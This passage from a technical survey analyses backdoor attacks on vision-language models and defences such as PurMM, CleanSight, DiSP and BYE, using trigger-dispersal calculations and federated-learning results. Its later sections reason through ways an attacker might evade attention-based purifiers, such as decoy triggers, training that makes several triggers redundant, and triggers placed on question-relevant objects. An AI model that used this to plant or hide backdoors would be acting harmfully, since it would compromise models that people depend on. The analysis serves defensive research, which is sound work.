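In these LLaVA-1.5 tests, the purifiers did better on captions than on questions, but each left a much higher ASR than the attention-based defence in the same column. The gap was small on InternVL2.5 with Flickr30k, where ZIP left an ASR of 33.70% and PurMM left 27.30%. The purifiers work better against some triggers than against a patch. Against WaNet, which warps the image slightly, ZIP reduced ASR to between 1.95% and 7.03%, probably because blurring destroys such a fine distortion. The comparison is a little unfair to BDMAE because it was designed for classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues kept only its structural-similarity component when they adapted it.

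### Repairing the model instead of each image

PurMM and CleanSight leave the backdoor in the weights, so they have to find the trigger again in every image. A defender who can retrain the model needs to erase triggers only once, in the training data. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, called DiSP, to protect models that start an answer as a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. These models are trained with a special mask vector that stands for a blank, and they also work well when that vector replaces part of the image.

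DiSP first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, which implants the backdoor. For each training image, it then estimates how much the model's first prediction would change if the mask vector replaced visual token i:

saliency of token i = ½ Δeᵢᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ Δeᵢ

Δeᵢ is the difference between the token's vector and the mask vector. Jᵢ describes how the scores for possible output words respond to a small change in the token, and F converts the change in scores into a change in the predicted probabilities. DiSP masks the tokens with the highest saliency, runs the backdoored model again, and pairs the new answer with the original, unmasked image in the training set. It then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten data. Because saliency measures a token's effect on the output, an attention sink that contributes little should not rank highly.

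The main tests used a black 20-by-20-pixel patch as the trigger. On LLaDA-V, one of the two models, DiSP reduced ASR from 98.5% to 1.0% for an attack that makes the model refuse, and from over 90% to 0.5% for two other attacks. Performance on MMMU, a broad benchmark of image questions, hardly changed. For comparison, Wan and colleagues used perfect knowledge of which examples were poisoned to delete them all, then fine-tuned again on the rest. The refusal attack still worked on 95% of triggered images. DiSP evidently works better because it keeps the triggered images and teaches the model to answer them normally.

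DiSP doesn't need to mask precisely, because the masks only affect the answers in the training data and the finished model receives complete images. It masked 30% of the visual tokens on LLaDA-V and 50% on LaViDa, the other model, far more than the patch covers. But the defender needs the poisoned dataset and control of the training, so DiSP can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

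Someone in that position could edit the weights directly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, a paper that shares several authors with CleanSight, describe a way to do this for the connector. They subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the change ΔW that fine-tuning made, and extract its strongest directions. They do the same for a model that they have trained for a few steps on clean examples. Most of the directions in the two changes lie within 30 degrees of each other, but for all six attacks they tested, one direction in the backdoored model was more than 70 degrees away. They then remove every direction that deviates by more than 50 degrees:

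repaired weights = suspect weights − ΔW D Dᵀ

This method does not search images for a trigger, so dispersal can affect it only by changing how fine-tuning alters the weights. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero, but the six attacks include no trigger made of several separate patches, only some that cover the whole image, so the effect of dispersal is unknown.

### Does the trigger stay in its own tokens?

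Accurate localisation is enough for a defence that erases tokens only if the trigger's influence is confined to the tokens that cover it. A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it may not be. They replaced CleanSight's selection with a random one that removed 90% of the visual tokens. On VQAv2, ASR was 100% for the patch and the blended picture and 98.83% for the invisible trigger, the same as with no defence. They use this to show that the choice of tokens matters, but they don't discuss what the patch result implies about how far the trigger's influence spreads.

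The patch is 30 pixels wide and sits at the upper left of the image. On LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, it would cover two 14-pixel patches and part of a third in each direction, touching 3 × 3 = 9 tokens. The chance that random removal takes all nine is about 0.9⁹, or 39%. If only those nine tokens carried the trigger, the backdoor should have failed on about 39% of images, so ASR could not have been much above 61%. If the patch was added to a larger photograph before resizing, it would touch fewer tokens and the expected ASR would be lower, for example about 34% with four tokens.

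Chance can't explain the difference. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/256, so there were probably 256 test images. Around 100 of them should have lost every token under the patch, and all of those still produced the attacker's phrase. This suggests that other tokens had picked up enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, and that the remaining tenth, about 58 tokens, usually included some of them.

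This inference assumes that the random removal used one selection per image and kept it in all later layers, which the paper doesn't specify. If the code drew a new selection in each layer, at least one trigger token would survive somewhere in almost every image, and we could infer nothing about spreading from the result.

The inference also assumes that the question's words hadn't already picked up information from the trigger. CleanSight's normal results support this assumption, because the backdoor fails even though CleanSight also leaves the words unchanged. But a weak trace of the trigger in the words might be enough to activate the backdoor when nine-tenths of the image is missing and the model has little other information to use.

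Information from a trigger could spread to other visual tokens in both the encoder and the language model. Every patch can attend to every other patch in the encoder. The language model lets a visual token attend only to earlier ones, but a patch at the upper left comes near the start of the sequence, so nearly all the other visual tokens can attend to it during the 12 layers before CleanSight intervenes.

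Research on ordinary image encoders makes the first route plausible. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) tested how well a classifier could identify an image from a single token. The classifier did much better with tokens whose vectors were unusually long than with normal ones, even though each token nominally represents one small patch. The paper hypothesizes that large encoders reuse redundant tokens to store information about the whole image, discarding what the patch itself showed. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), such tokens appear in areas with little information. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), the original paper predicts them in encoders with more than 300 million parameters. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has about that many.

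A token for a patch of empty sky might therefore hold a summary of the image, including the black square, and fine-tuning could teach the model to respond to that summary. None of these papers tested a backdoored model, so this is still a hypothesis.

PurMM's results limit how much the encoder alone can contribute to the attack, at least on LLaVA-1.5. PurMM erases tokens before the language model can spread trigger information, so the surviving tokens keep only what the encoder gave them. That was rarely enough to activate the backdoor, as the ASR was 0.84%. But PurMM combines detections from all 32 layers, so it may erase background tokens that carry trigger information as well as the tokens under the patch. CleanSight's low threshold may have the same effect. If so, both defences work partly because they are imprecise, and a more precise localiser could perform worse. Removing only the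 tokens under the patch would test this, but neither paper reports that experiment.

Spreading would help an attacker who disperses triggers, because each trigger could leave traces in the background tokens, and those traces might add up even if the defence erased every trigger exactly. A defender could avoid this by erasing pixels, as Februus does. PurMM already runs the model twice, so it could cover the suspect patches in the image and encode it again with little extra computation. The defender would need to choose the fill carefully, because black patches would recreate the trigger in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

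### The cost of erasing more

Erasing a wider area guards against leftover traces but loses more of the image. When Jiang and colleagues switched off PurMM's filter, so that the method erased every token flagged in any layer, recovery performance fell from 83.94% to 75.81% on ScienceQA and from 72.56% to 67.42% on IconQA. Zhang and colleagues made CleanSight prune every image, not just those its detector flagged. Clean scores on VQAv2 dropped by about 9 to 14 points, which reflects how much useful content the pruning removes.

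Masking can cause only a modest loss of clean performance if the right tokens are chosen. Wan and colleagues masked the 45% of visual tokens with the highest saliency, and their models kept about 89% to 91% of their clean performance on MMMU. When around 75% of tokens were masked, however, the refusal attack's ASR began to rise again. They think the models were declining to answer because too little visual information remained, and this attack counts refusals as successes.

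Februus has the same problem with large triggers. When a sticky note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, ASR after purification was only 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%, compared with 96.64% for the normal trigger. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image.

A few small triggers stay well below that. On LLaVA-1.5, the centred square touches a 2 by 2 block of tokens, and adding a one-token margin brings the total to 16 tokens, or 2.8% of the image. Three such squares with non-overlapping margins would take up 48 tokens, or 8.3%. Removing that much area should do little harm in itself, but an attacker can put the triggers on the objects that the question is about, so that the defence has to erase the evidence for the correct answer. The attacker's phrase would then disappear and ASR would be very low, but the model would still answer wrongly,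 which only recovery performance would show.

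## Spreading attention over two or three triggers

An attacker who adds more triggers to an image hopes that each will draw less attention than a single trigger would, so that no region stands out. How well this works depends mostly on the total attention the triggers draw.

Suppose an image has M visual tokens, n of which carry a trigger, and the trigger tokens have an attention share s. If they divide it equally, each gets s/n. The other M − n tokens divide the remaining 1 − s, so each of them gets (1 − s)/(M − n). The contrast is the ratio of the two:

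contrast = [s / (1 − s)] × [(M − n) / n]

On LLaVA-1.5, M is 576 and a centred square touches four tokens. The table gives the contrast for three attention shares.

| Triggers | Trigger tokens | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 143 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 71 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 47 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 48 | 192 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

If the triggers draw half the attention, going from one to three lowers the contrast from 143 to 47, which is still an obvious peak. To lower it to 2, the attacker would have to cover 192 tokens, a third of the image. If the triggers draw only 2% of the attention, three of them have a contrast of about 1, because 12 of 576 tokens would get 2.1% even if the model divided its attention evenly.

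Adding a few patches therefore barely hides the trigger, while lowering the total share of attention would hide it well. Cutting the share from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the contrast by nine, but adding two triggers divides it by only three. Dispersal does let the attacker keep a larger total share. At a contrast of 2, a single trigger can have 1.4% of the attention and three triggers can have 4.1% between them, still only about 1.4% each. An attacker who controls the training might be able to lower the share directly.

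### What the calculation assumes

This is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. It assumes an even background and equal triggers, and holds the total share fixed as the number of triggers changes.

Assuming a fixed share favours the attacker. Training could equally teach the model to give every trigger token the same high score. In the earlier softmax example, a score 5 above the background gave each trigger token about 148 times as much attention as a background token. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of triggers, so using three instead of one would raise their total share from 51% to 76% and the attacker would gain nothing. Two papers have tested several triggers per image against attention-based defences for vision-language models, but neither reports the triggers' total share in its main text, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

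An even background favours the defender, because any contrast above 1 would separate the triggers perfectly. But real images contain attention sinks and objects that deserve attention. Suppose an image has four sink tokens and the purifier uses k-means with two groups. With one trigger at a contrast of 143, k-means would group the trigger with the background only if each sink got more than about 343 times the background attention. With three triggers at a contrast of 47, the threshold would fall to about 138 times, which is still extreme.

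The figure of four tokens per trigger holds for a square at the exact centre. At a random position, a 21-pixel square spans two or three of the 14-pixel patches in each direction, so it touches four, six or nine tokens, with an average of 5.9. Three randomly placed squares would touch about 18 tokens. If they drew half the attention together, the contrast would be 31 instead of 47. Some of those tokens would contain only a thin strip of a square and would probably draw less attention than the rest.

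A coarser grid lowers the contrast further, which helps the attacker even with a single trigger. With 256 visual tokens and four tokens per trigger, the contrast is 63 when one trigger receives half the attention and 20 when three triggers share that half.

### Unequal triggers

Clustering works best when the triggers are equally strong. Suppose an image has two triggers of four tokens each. Each token of the stronger trigger gets 10% of the attention given to the image, each token of the weaker one gets 3%, and the other 568 tokens get about 0.08% each. Together, the triggers get 52% of the attention. Even the weaker one has a contrast of about 35, so a person looking at the attention map would easily see both.

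K-means with two groups isolates only the stronger trigger. The algorithm looks for the division with the smallest sum of squared deviations from the group means:

- With only the stronger trigger in the top group, the sum is about 0.0034.
- With both triggers in the top group, the sum is about 0.0098.

The weaker trigger receives only 29% as much attention above the background as the stronger one, well short of the 41% it would need by the earlier calculation.

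If the eight tokens had divided the same 52% equally, each would have had 0.065 and k-means would have flagged them all. An uneven division therefore protects only the weaker trigger. An attacker could use a strong trigger as a decoy, so that the purifier removes it and leaves a weaker one in the image. This works only if the weaker trigger can activate the backdoor alone.

PurMM's union over layers gives it some protection. Suppose that in another deep layer the same tokens get 0.08 and 0.05. The weaker trigger's attention above the background is then 62% of the stronger one's, so k-means puts both in the top group and the union includes both. The union doesn't help, however, if the same cause produces the gap in every layer, such as one trigger being much fainter than the other.

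A second pass would help in that case, as it would with Februus. If the remaining tokens divide the freed attention in proportion, each weak trigger token rises from 0.03 to 0.05 and k-means isolates the trigger easily. PurMM already runs the model on the altered tokens to get its final answer, so it could record the attention again during that run. If it found more tokens to erase, it would need a third run. It would also have to ignore the tokens it had already set to zero, because they stay in the sequence and can still receive attention.

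Each extra pass would also remove more of a clean image, so the defence would need a rule for when to stop. CleanSight's detection test could be that rule. Jiang and colleagues don't describe a second pass of this kind.

CleanSight's fixed threshold would catch both triggers in this example without a second pass. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the image, a token with 0.03 of the image's share gets 0.009 of the head's total. That is nine times the higher of the two thresholds Zhang and colleagues used.

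### Attention entropy

A defender can also measure how concentrated the attention is without first deciding which tokens belong to a trigger. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, do this with entropy. Their method is BYE (short for "Believe Your Eyes"), the training-data filter mentioned earlier. For each layer, it takes the attention that the model gives to the image when it is about to produce the first word of its answer, averages this over the heads, and computes:

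H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + a₅₇₆ ln a₅₇₆)

Here aⱼ is the share of attention that visual token j gets. H is zero if one token gets all the attention and reaches its maximum, ln 576 (about 6.36), if every token gets the same amount. A trigger that gets a lot of attention lowers H.

BYE works as follows:

1. The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, which implants any backdoor, and computes the entropy of every training example in every layer.
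2. In each layer, BYE fits two normal distributions to these entropies, on the assumption that poisoned examples form a low group and clean ones a high group. It measures their separation as |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group.
3. It keeps the layers in which the separation is at least 2 and averages each example's entropy over them.
4. It fits two distributions to the averages and deletes the examples in the lower group. The defender then fine-tunes again on the rest.

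The assumptions behind the contrast formula also give a formula for entropy:

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + s ln n + (1 − s) ln(M − n)

Tripling the number of trigger tokens raises the third term by s × ln 3 and lowers the last term by a negligible amount. With half the attention on the triggers, entropy rises by about 0.54, from 4.56 with one trigger to 5.10 with three, which closes about 30% of the gap to the maximum of 6.36. The attacker would do better to keep one trigger and lower its share of attention. At a share of 0.2, a single trigger gives an entropy of 5.86, which closes 72% of the gap.

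Rong and colleagues tested BYE against several triggers per image on LLaVA-1.5 with ScienceQA. One version placed two identical triggers symmetrically, and another placed triggers at fixed points on a grid, though the paper doesn't give the number of points. They report that BYE kept ASR low in both cases. With the grid instead of a single centred square, ASR rose from 0.05% to 1.16%, recall (the share of poisoned examples that BYE found) fell from 94.69% to 88.56%, and precision (the share of deleted examples that were poisoned) fell from 98.82% to 78.81%.

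The training set had 6,218 examples. If one in ten was poisoned, as in the paper's other experiments, BYE missed about 33 poisoned examples with one trigger and about 71 with the grid. It also deleted roughly 150 clean examples in the grid test, compared with about seven in the one-trigger test. So dispersal made the poisoned data harder to separate from the clean data.

Dispersal may not account for the whole decline. A single checkerboard patch reduced precision almost as much, to 80.10%, but recall was 95.81%. The lower recall with dispersed triggers is therefore better evidence that dispersal helped the attacker.

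The effect was probably smaller than the entropy formula predicts. On the single-trigger data, BYE still found usable layers when Rong and colleagues raised the required separation to 2.5, but none at 3, so the best layer's separation was between those values. If dispersal had narrowed the gap between the groups by 30% without changing their spread, the best layer's separation would have fallen to between 1.75 and 2.1, and BYE might have found no layer that met its threshold of 2. BYE still found most of the poisoned examples, possibly because several triggers together drew a larger share of attention than a single one.

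It is also unclear how much harm the 71 missed examples could do. The paper doesn't report the grid attack's ASR without a defence, and it includes no test of the attack on InternVL2.5, the other model in the study. InternVL2.5 seems more sensitive to missed examples. On a set of questions about satellite images, BYE missed about two of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet ASR after the second round of fine-tuning was 7.18%. With LLaVA-1.5 on the same data, BYE missed about six and ASR was zero.

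### PurMM's test with two and three triggers

BYE can average over thousands of training examples and tolerate some misses, but a purifier has to succeed on each image. Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM, again on LLaVA-1.5 with ScienceQA, against two identical triggers placed symmetrically and against three triggers at random positions. All figures in the table are percentages measured with PurMM running.

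| Arrangement | ASR | Clean performance | Recovery performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger at the centre | 0.84 | 84.63 | 83.94 |
| Two identical triggers, symmetrical | 2.93 | 80.12 | 82.00 |
| Three triggers, random positions | 3.57 | 80.96 | 82.70 |

Dispersal multiplied ASR by about 3.5 with two triggers and by slightly more than four with three. The ASR figures are consistent with a test set of 2,017 questions, the number Rong and colleagues used for ScienceQA. If the test set was that size, the attack succeeded on 17 images with one trigger, 59 with two and 72 with three. The rise from 17 to 59 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but the rise from 59 to 72 could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that a third trigger helps.

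Even so, PurMM stopped more than 96% of the attempts. The contrast formula would predict this if the triggers together held a large share of attention, because three equal triggers would still stand out clearly from the background.

The fall in clean performance is harder to interpret, because clean images contain no triggers and so the extra triggers can't have affected them directly. The clean scores differ between arrangements, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues trained a separate poisoned model for each one. The models trained on two or three triggers may have been worse at answering questions, or PurMM may have erased more useful tokens from their clean images. The undefended clean scores would distinguish these explanations, but the main text gives them only for the single trigger. Dispersal may not be the cause, because clean performance was even lower for two other types of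 trigger, at 79.51% for a pixel pattern and 78.08% for a logo.

With two and three triggers, the model's accuracy was also nearly two percentage points higher on purified images than on clean ones. The same happened with the pixel pattern and the logo. This seems odd, because adding a trigger and then erasing it should not improve an image. A plausible explanation is that triggers fill the top group in a triggered image, while in a clean image that group may contain tokens the model needs. If this is right, PurMM located the triggers well in most of the images that contained several.

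The most important missing figure is the ASR of the two new attacks without PurMM. The single trigger almost always worked on the undefended model. If the random arrangement had worked on only half of the images, an ASR of 3.57% would mean that PurMM failed to stop about 7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That would still be a good result for the defence, but weaker than it looks in the table.

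The test also leaves out InternVL2.5, the more obvious model on which to look for a successful dispersed attack, because even a single trigger often survived PurMM on it. The main text doesn't report a test with more than three triggers or with deliberately unequal triggers. Random positions may have created some inequality, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how much attention each trigger drew. They refer readers to Appendix C.3 for more details, but the version in the AAAI proceedings doesn't include that appendix.

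PurMM's result is not fully independent of BYE's. Xuankun Rong is the first author of the BYE paper and one of three equal first contributors to *PurMM*. Both tests used LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA and a symmetrical pair of triggers. In both, dispersal weakened the attention-based defence a little but did not defeat it. No other group has yet tried different models and a more determined attack.

### Several triggers in the model, one in the image

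Papers also use "multiple triggers" to describe a model that has learned several triggers when each input contains only one. Such experiments don't test dispersal, because each input has only one abnormal region to attract attention.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus against multiple triggers in two face-recognition experiments. In one, they put a Vietnamese flag on the clothing in 10% of the training images and a British flag in another 10%, and falsely labeled all of these images as the same target person. Anyone could then impersonate the target by wearing either flag. Februus reduced ASR from 100% to 0.01%. In the other experiment, each trigger had its own target identity, and ASR fell from 100% to an average of 0.04%. These results show that Februus can handle a model with more than one backdoor, since its heatmap depends only on the trigger in the current image.

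Doan and colleagues' split-trigger test put several pieces in the same image. They intended it as an attack on the restoration step, which would have to fill several gaps at once. Februus cut ASR from 100% to 0.32%, and accuracy on the repaired images was 91.42%, compared with 91.81% on clean images before Februus. With an ordinary trigger on the same face dataset, ASR after purification had been zero, so splitting the trigger helped the attacker very slightly, as it did with PurMM. The paper illustrates the attack with a two-piece trigger and doesn't report how much heat each piece produced, so we can infer little from the result about unequal pieces.

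In *MTAttack* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Pang and colleagues train vision-language models with up to four triggers, each tied to a different output. One trigger might make the model describe any photograph as a picture of Joe Biden, and another as a picture of Taylor Swift. The main difficulty is that the model confuses the triggers. When they adapted an older attack, ReFool, to four targets on LLaVA-1.5, it produced the right target for only 48.23% of triggered Flickr30k images and one of the other targets for 50.25%.

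MTAttack avoids this by designing the triggers together before fine-tuning. Each trigger is a faint pattern added to the whole image, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. The attacker uses only the model's image encoder to adjust the patterns until images with the same trigger have similar internal representations, well separated from those of clean images and images with other triggers. With four targets on Flickr30k, ASR rose to 98.13% and confusion fell to 1.85%.

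This confusion wouldn't matter to an attacker who disperses triggers that all lead to the same output, because mistaking one for another wouldn't change that output. MTAttack is therefore not evidence that several triggers in one image would interfere with each other. It also isn't evidence that they would evade purification, because Wang and colleagues didn't test it against a defence that uses attention to locate the trigger. They tested it against blurring, random cropping, JPEG compression, a filter for poisoned data and further training on clean examples.

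### Triggers that cover the whole image

Dispersal is greatest when the trigger covers the whole image. Every visual token then carries part of the trigger, so n equals M. The contrast formula no longer applies because there is no background to compare with, and a defence can't erase every affected token without erasing the whole image.

The attention may still be uneven, however. Zhang and colleagues show attention maps for a trigger that covers the whole image, and these still peak at particular tokens. The defence can therefore remove the tokens the model relies on most, even though the others also contain traces of the trigger.

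CleanSight worked well against the Blended attack, which uses a faint Hello Kitty picture. The attack success rate (ASR) was zero on VQAv2 and COCO, 2.73% on OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and 2.34% on Flickr8k captions. The pixel-based purifiers did much worse. On VQAv2, ZIP left an ASR of 84.77% and SampDetox left 98.83%.

PurMM might do worse against a trigger that covers the whole image, because its relative cut might leave too many tokens in place. Jiang and colleagues restrict their threat model to small local triggers and don't report a test on a whole-image one. In CleanSight's control experiment, the Blended attack survived when tokens were removed at random, so a small remainder of a whole-image trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. However, removing the most strongly attended tokens is more effective than removing random ones.

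Entropy could also fail by causing BYE to delete the wrong examples. BYE deletes the group with lower entropy. If a whole-image trigger made attention more even, the poisoned examples would have higher entropy than the clean ones, so BYE would keep them and delete clean data. Rong and colleagues tested only patches, so this possibility is inferred from the formula.

CleanSight's fixed threshold makes it easier to calculate how far an attacker would have to spread the attention. Suppose a head gives the trigger tokens a total attention A, measured as a fraction of everything the head attends to, and the n tokens divide it equally. They escape if each gets no more than the threshold τ:

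A / n ≤ τ, or n ≥ A / τ

If A is 0.3 and τ is 0.001, the attacker needs at least 300 tokens. Three small squares covering 12 tokens are not enough, since each token would get 0.025, or 25 times the threshold. A trigger that covers all 576 tokens could escape in that head if its attention were even enough. At the lower threshold of 0.0001, the attacker would need 3,000 tokens, more than the image has, so A would have to be much smaller.

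This fits the earlier finding that the Blended attack needed a slightly lower threshold than the others. As Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold, answers on triggered images first improved and then got only slightly worse, even though CleanSight had begun to remove some harmless tokens. They suggest that the early layers had passed on the useful content of those tokens before CleanSight removed them.

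## Triggers that work alone and triggers that work only together

Dispersing triggers across an image helps the attacker if any one of them can activate the backdoor, because the attack succeeds when the purifier misses even one. Dispersal helps the defender if the model responds only when all the triggers are present, because the purifier then needs to remove only one to stop the attack.

A simple model covers these cases and the ones in between. Suppose trigger i adds an amount wᵢ to the model's preference for the attacker's answer, and the backdoor activates when the triggers left in the image add up to more than a threshold θ:

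backdoor active if (sum of wᵢ over the surviving triggers) > θ

Take θ = 7:

- Redundant triggers each exceed the threshold alone. With two triggers worth 8 each, the purifier has to remove both.
- Cooperating triggers exceed it only together. With two triggers worth 4 each, removing either one leaves 4 and the attack fails.
- Additive triggers accumulate, and the attacker may use more of them than the attack needs. With three triggers worth 4 each, removing one leaves 8 and the attack still works. Removing two stops it.

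Additive triggers can also be unequal. If they contribute 5, 3 and 3, removing the strongest leaves 6 and stops the attack, but removing one of the others leaves 8 and the attack still works. A localiser that finds only the most conspicuous trigger would succeed if that trigger is also the most influential. A real network may not add up evidence this way, but the additive model is enough to show what a purifier has to achieve.

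### The chance that an attack survives

Suppose an image has k equal triggers and the purifier misses each one independently with probability q. Then:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

chance that all survive = qᵏ

Redundant triggers need only the first of these events, and cooperating triggers need the second. If the attack needs at least m of the k triggers, its chance of success is the sum of C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ for j from m to k, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of k.

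The table compares two values of q. The first, 0.84%, is the ASR with one trigger under PurMM on LLaVA-1.5 and ScienceQA. The second, 34%, is the share of single-trigger attacks that still succeed under PurMM, out of those that succeed without it, on InternVL2.5 and IconQA.

| Triggers | Survives if q = 0.84% | Survives if q = 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Two redundant | 1.7% | 56% |
| Three redundant | 2.5% | 71% |
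| Three additive, any two needed | 0.02% | 27% |
| Two cooperating | 0.007% | 12% |
| Three cooperating | 0.00006% | 4% |

Even redundant triggers gain the attacker only a percentage point or two against an accurate purifier, but two of them would make a mediocre purifier fail most of the time, even if it usually works against one. Cooperating triggers would make the same mediocre purifier look much better than it is. An ASR for several triggers therefore means little unless the tester also reports how they combine.

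PurMM's measured ASR was 2.93% with two triggers and 3.57% with three, above the 1.7% and 2.5% that redundancy predicts. Part of the gap could be noise in q, the single-trigger figure, which is probably based on only 17 successful attacks. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.3%, and at the upper end redundancy would predict about 2.7% and 4.0%. The purifier may also miss each trigger slightly more often when several share the attention. Miss rates of about 1.5% per trigger with two triggers and 1.2% with three would reproduce the measured figures.

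The results fit less well with triggers that work only together. If both triggers had to survive, PurMM would have to miss each at least 2.93% of the time, and about 17% of the time if the misses were independent. With three triggers and independent misses, it would have to miss each about 33% of the time. That would be a very large drop in accuracy for a localiser that almost always stopped a single trigger.

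This comparison is only suggestive, because residual ASR does not directly measure how often the purifier misses a trigger. An attack can succeed after the purifier has erased every token under the trigger, if other tokens have picked up traces of it. It can also fail when part of the trigger remains. It is also doubtful that the purifier misses each trigger independently, since whatever makes one trigger hard to find in an image, such as a strong attention sink, could hide the others. If the purifier always missed the triggers on the same images, adding triggers would not change the ASR, however they combined.

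The most direct evidence would be the ASR with only one trigger present on the models that Jiang and colleagues trained with two or three triggers, but the main text of *PurMM* doesn't report it. A tester could measure it in minutes by stamping a single square on each test image and running the model without the defence.

### How training determines the combination

The attacker can use the training images to influence how triggers combine. The best measurements of this come from research on federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data. They send only the resulting changes, not the training images, to a server that merges them.

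In 2020 Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) for this setting. The attacker splits a trigger into pieces, and each malicious participant stamps one piece on its own training images. Once the server has merged the participants' changes, the attacker activates the backdoor with the complete pattern. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) likewise distinguishes the local pieces used in training from the global trigger that combines them for activation.

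The trigger was split to make each participant look less suspicious, not to hide it from an attention map. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) says that the split makes the attack more effective and gets it past robust aggregation, which servers use to discount abnormal updates. The original pieces are thin bars only a few pixels apart in one corner of the image, so the complete trigger is still compact. When Abbasi and colleagues say that the attack reduces visibility, they mean visibility at each participant.

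In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether small image classifiers trained on pieces of a trigger learn one composite trigger. They trained some models with four attackers who each used one piece, and others with four attackers who all used the complete trigger. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) for every combination of pieces.

In models trained on separate pieces of the trigger, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's attack success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete pattern. If the full trigger worked on 95% of images, the best piece alone would work on about 82% in the first case and 18% in the second. A purifier that removed everything except the best piece would therefore usually fail to stop the first attack but would usually stop the second.

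In a third group of models, where each attacker used two neighbouring pieces, the median was 62%. So the less of the trigger each poisoned image contained, the better the model learned to respond to a piece on its own.

Lian and colleagues also sorted the models into classes. A model shows "necessary composition", which corresponds to cooperating triggers, if the full trigger has an ASR of at least 80% and every smaller set of pieces stays at or below 20%. The trigger's pieces are "independently effective" if at least one reaches 80% alone. The remaining models with a working backdoor show "partial composition", which is closest to additive triggers.

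| Training images contained | Necessary | Partial | Independently effective | Backdoor not implanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece each | 0 | 24 | 19 | 17 |
| Two neighbouring pieces each | 0 | 51 | 5 | 4 |
| The complete trigger | 0 | 57 | 0 | 3 |

None of the 180 models needed all four pieces. Partial composition was the most common result in every group, so neither pure redundancy nor pure cooperation describes most of these backdoors. An "independently effective" backdoor is not necessarily redundant, because the class requires only one strong piece. If there is only one, a purifier could stop the attack by removing it, even if it missed some of the others.

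In PurMM's test, Jiang and colleagues appear to have stamped all the triggers on each poisoned image. Lian and colleagues did something similar when they trained on the complete pattern, and single pieces of it were then weak triggers. If the same held for LLaVA-1.5, the triggers in PurMM's test would be additive, and the test would have been easier for the defence than one with redundant triggers.

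But Jiang and colleagues' two triggers were identical, and their three triggers appeared at random positions, so the model may have learned to respond to any black square. Nothing in the training data would have taught it to require a second one. The bars in the federated experiments were also much smaller, and the models were classifiers trained on small images, so the percentages may not apply to a vision-language model.

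An attacker who can only supply data could try to make the triggers redundant by putting one square on each poisoned image, in varying positions and always with the attacker's answer. At test time, the attacker would stamp several squares on the image. To make the triggers work only together, the attacker could add images with only some of the triggers and the correct answer, which would teach the model that one trigger is not enough. Lian and colleagues' training sets had no such counterexamples, which may be why none of their models needed every piece. The main text of *PurMM* reports neither kind of attack.

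### What splitting gained the attacker

The early claims for DBA came from comparing several attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, to one attacker with the full trigger. Lian and colleagues measured the effect of adding attackers separately from the effect of splitting the trigger. Going from one attacker to several raised the average attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points in the comparisons where both versions had the same opportunity for tuning. Most of the advantage therefore came from the extra poisoned updates.

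Splitting can also dilute the strength of the attack, according to *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025), so that the attacker needs more poisoned samples to compensate. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) had earlier tried to improve coverage by giving each malicious participant a different combination of the pieces. Lian and colleagues tested a version of this with 14 attackers. On CIFAR-10 it beat the complete trigger by 1.0 point when the poisoning stopped and by 9.1 points after 100 further rounds of clean training. Adding the 13 extra attackers had gained about 49 and 58 points at those same two times.

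The placement of the pieces made more difference. On CIFAR-10 with one of the networks, Lian and colleagues measured ASR after 100 rounds of clean training. The split attack's ASR was 9.6 points lower than the complete trigger's with the original compact layout, 3.8 points higher with the bars 8 pixels apart, and 16.6 points higher with one piece in each corner. The complete trigger gained only 2.3 points from the move to the corners. The experiment doesn't show whether the distance between the pieces or their position at the edge of the image was responsible.

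Later tests against defences gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, three methods that filter participants' updates left the complete trigger with an ASR of 9.4% to 27.7% and the compact split trigger with 3.0% to 8.8%, so splitting did not help the trigger evade these filters. Lian and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from the finished model and then trains the model to ignore it. In the corner layout, the split backdoor kept an ASR of 58.4% after this repair and the complete one kept 35.4%, which widened the gap between them from 7.1 to 23 points.

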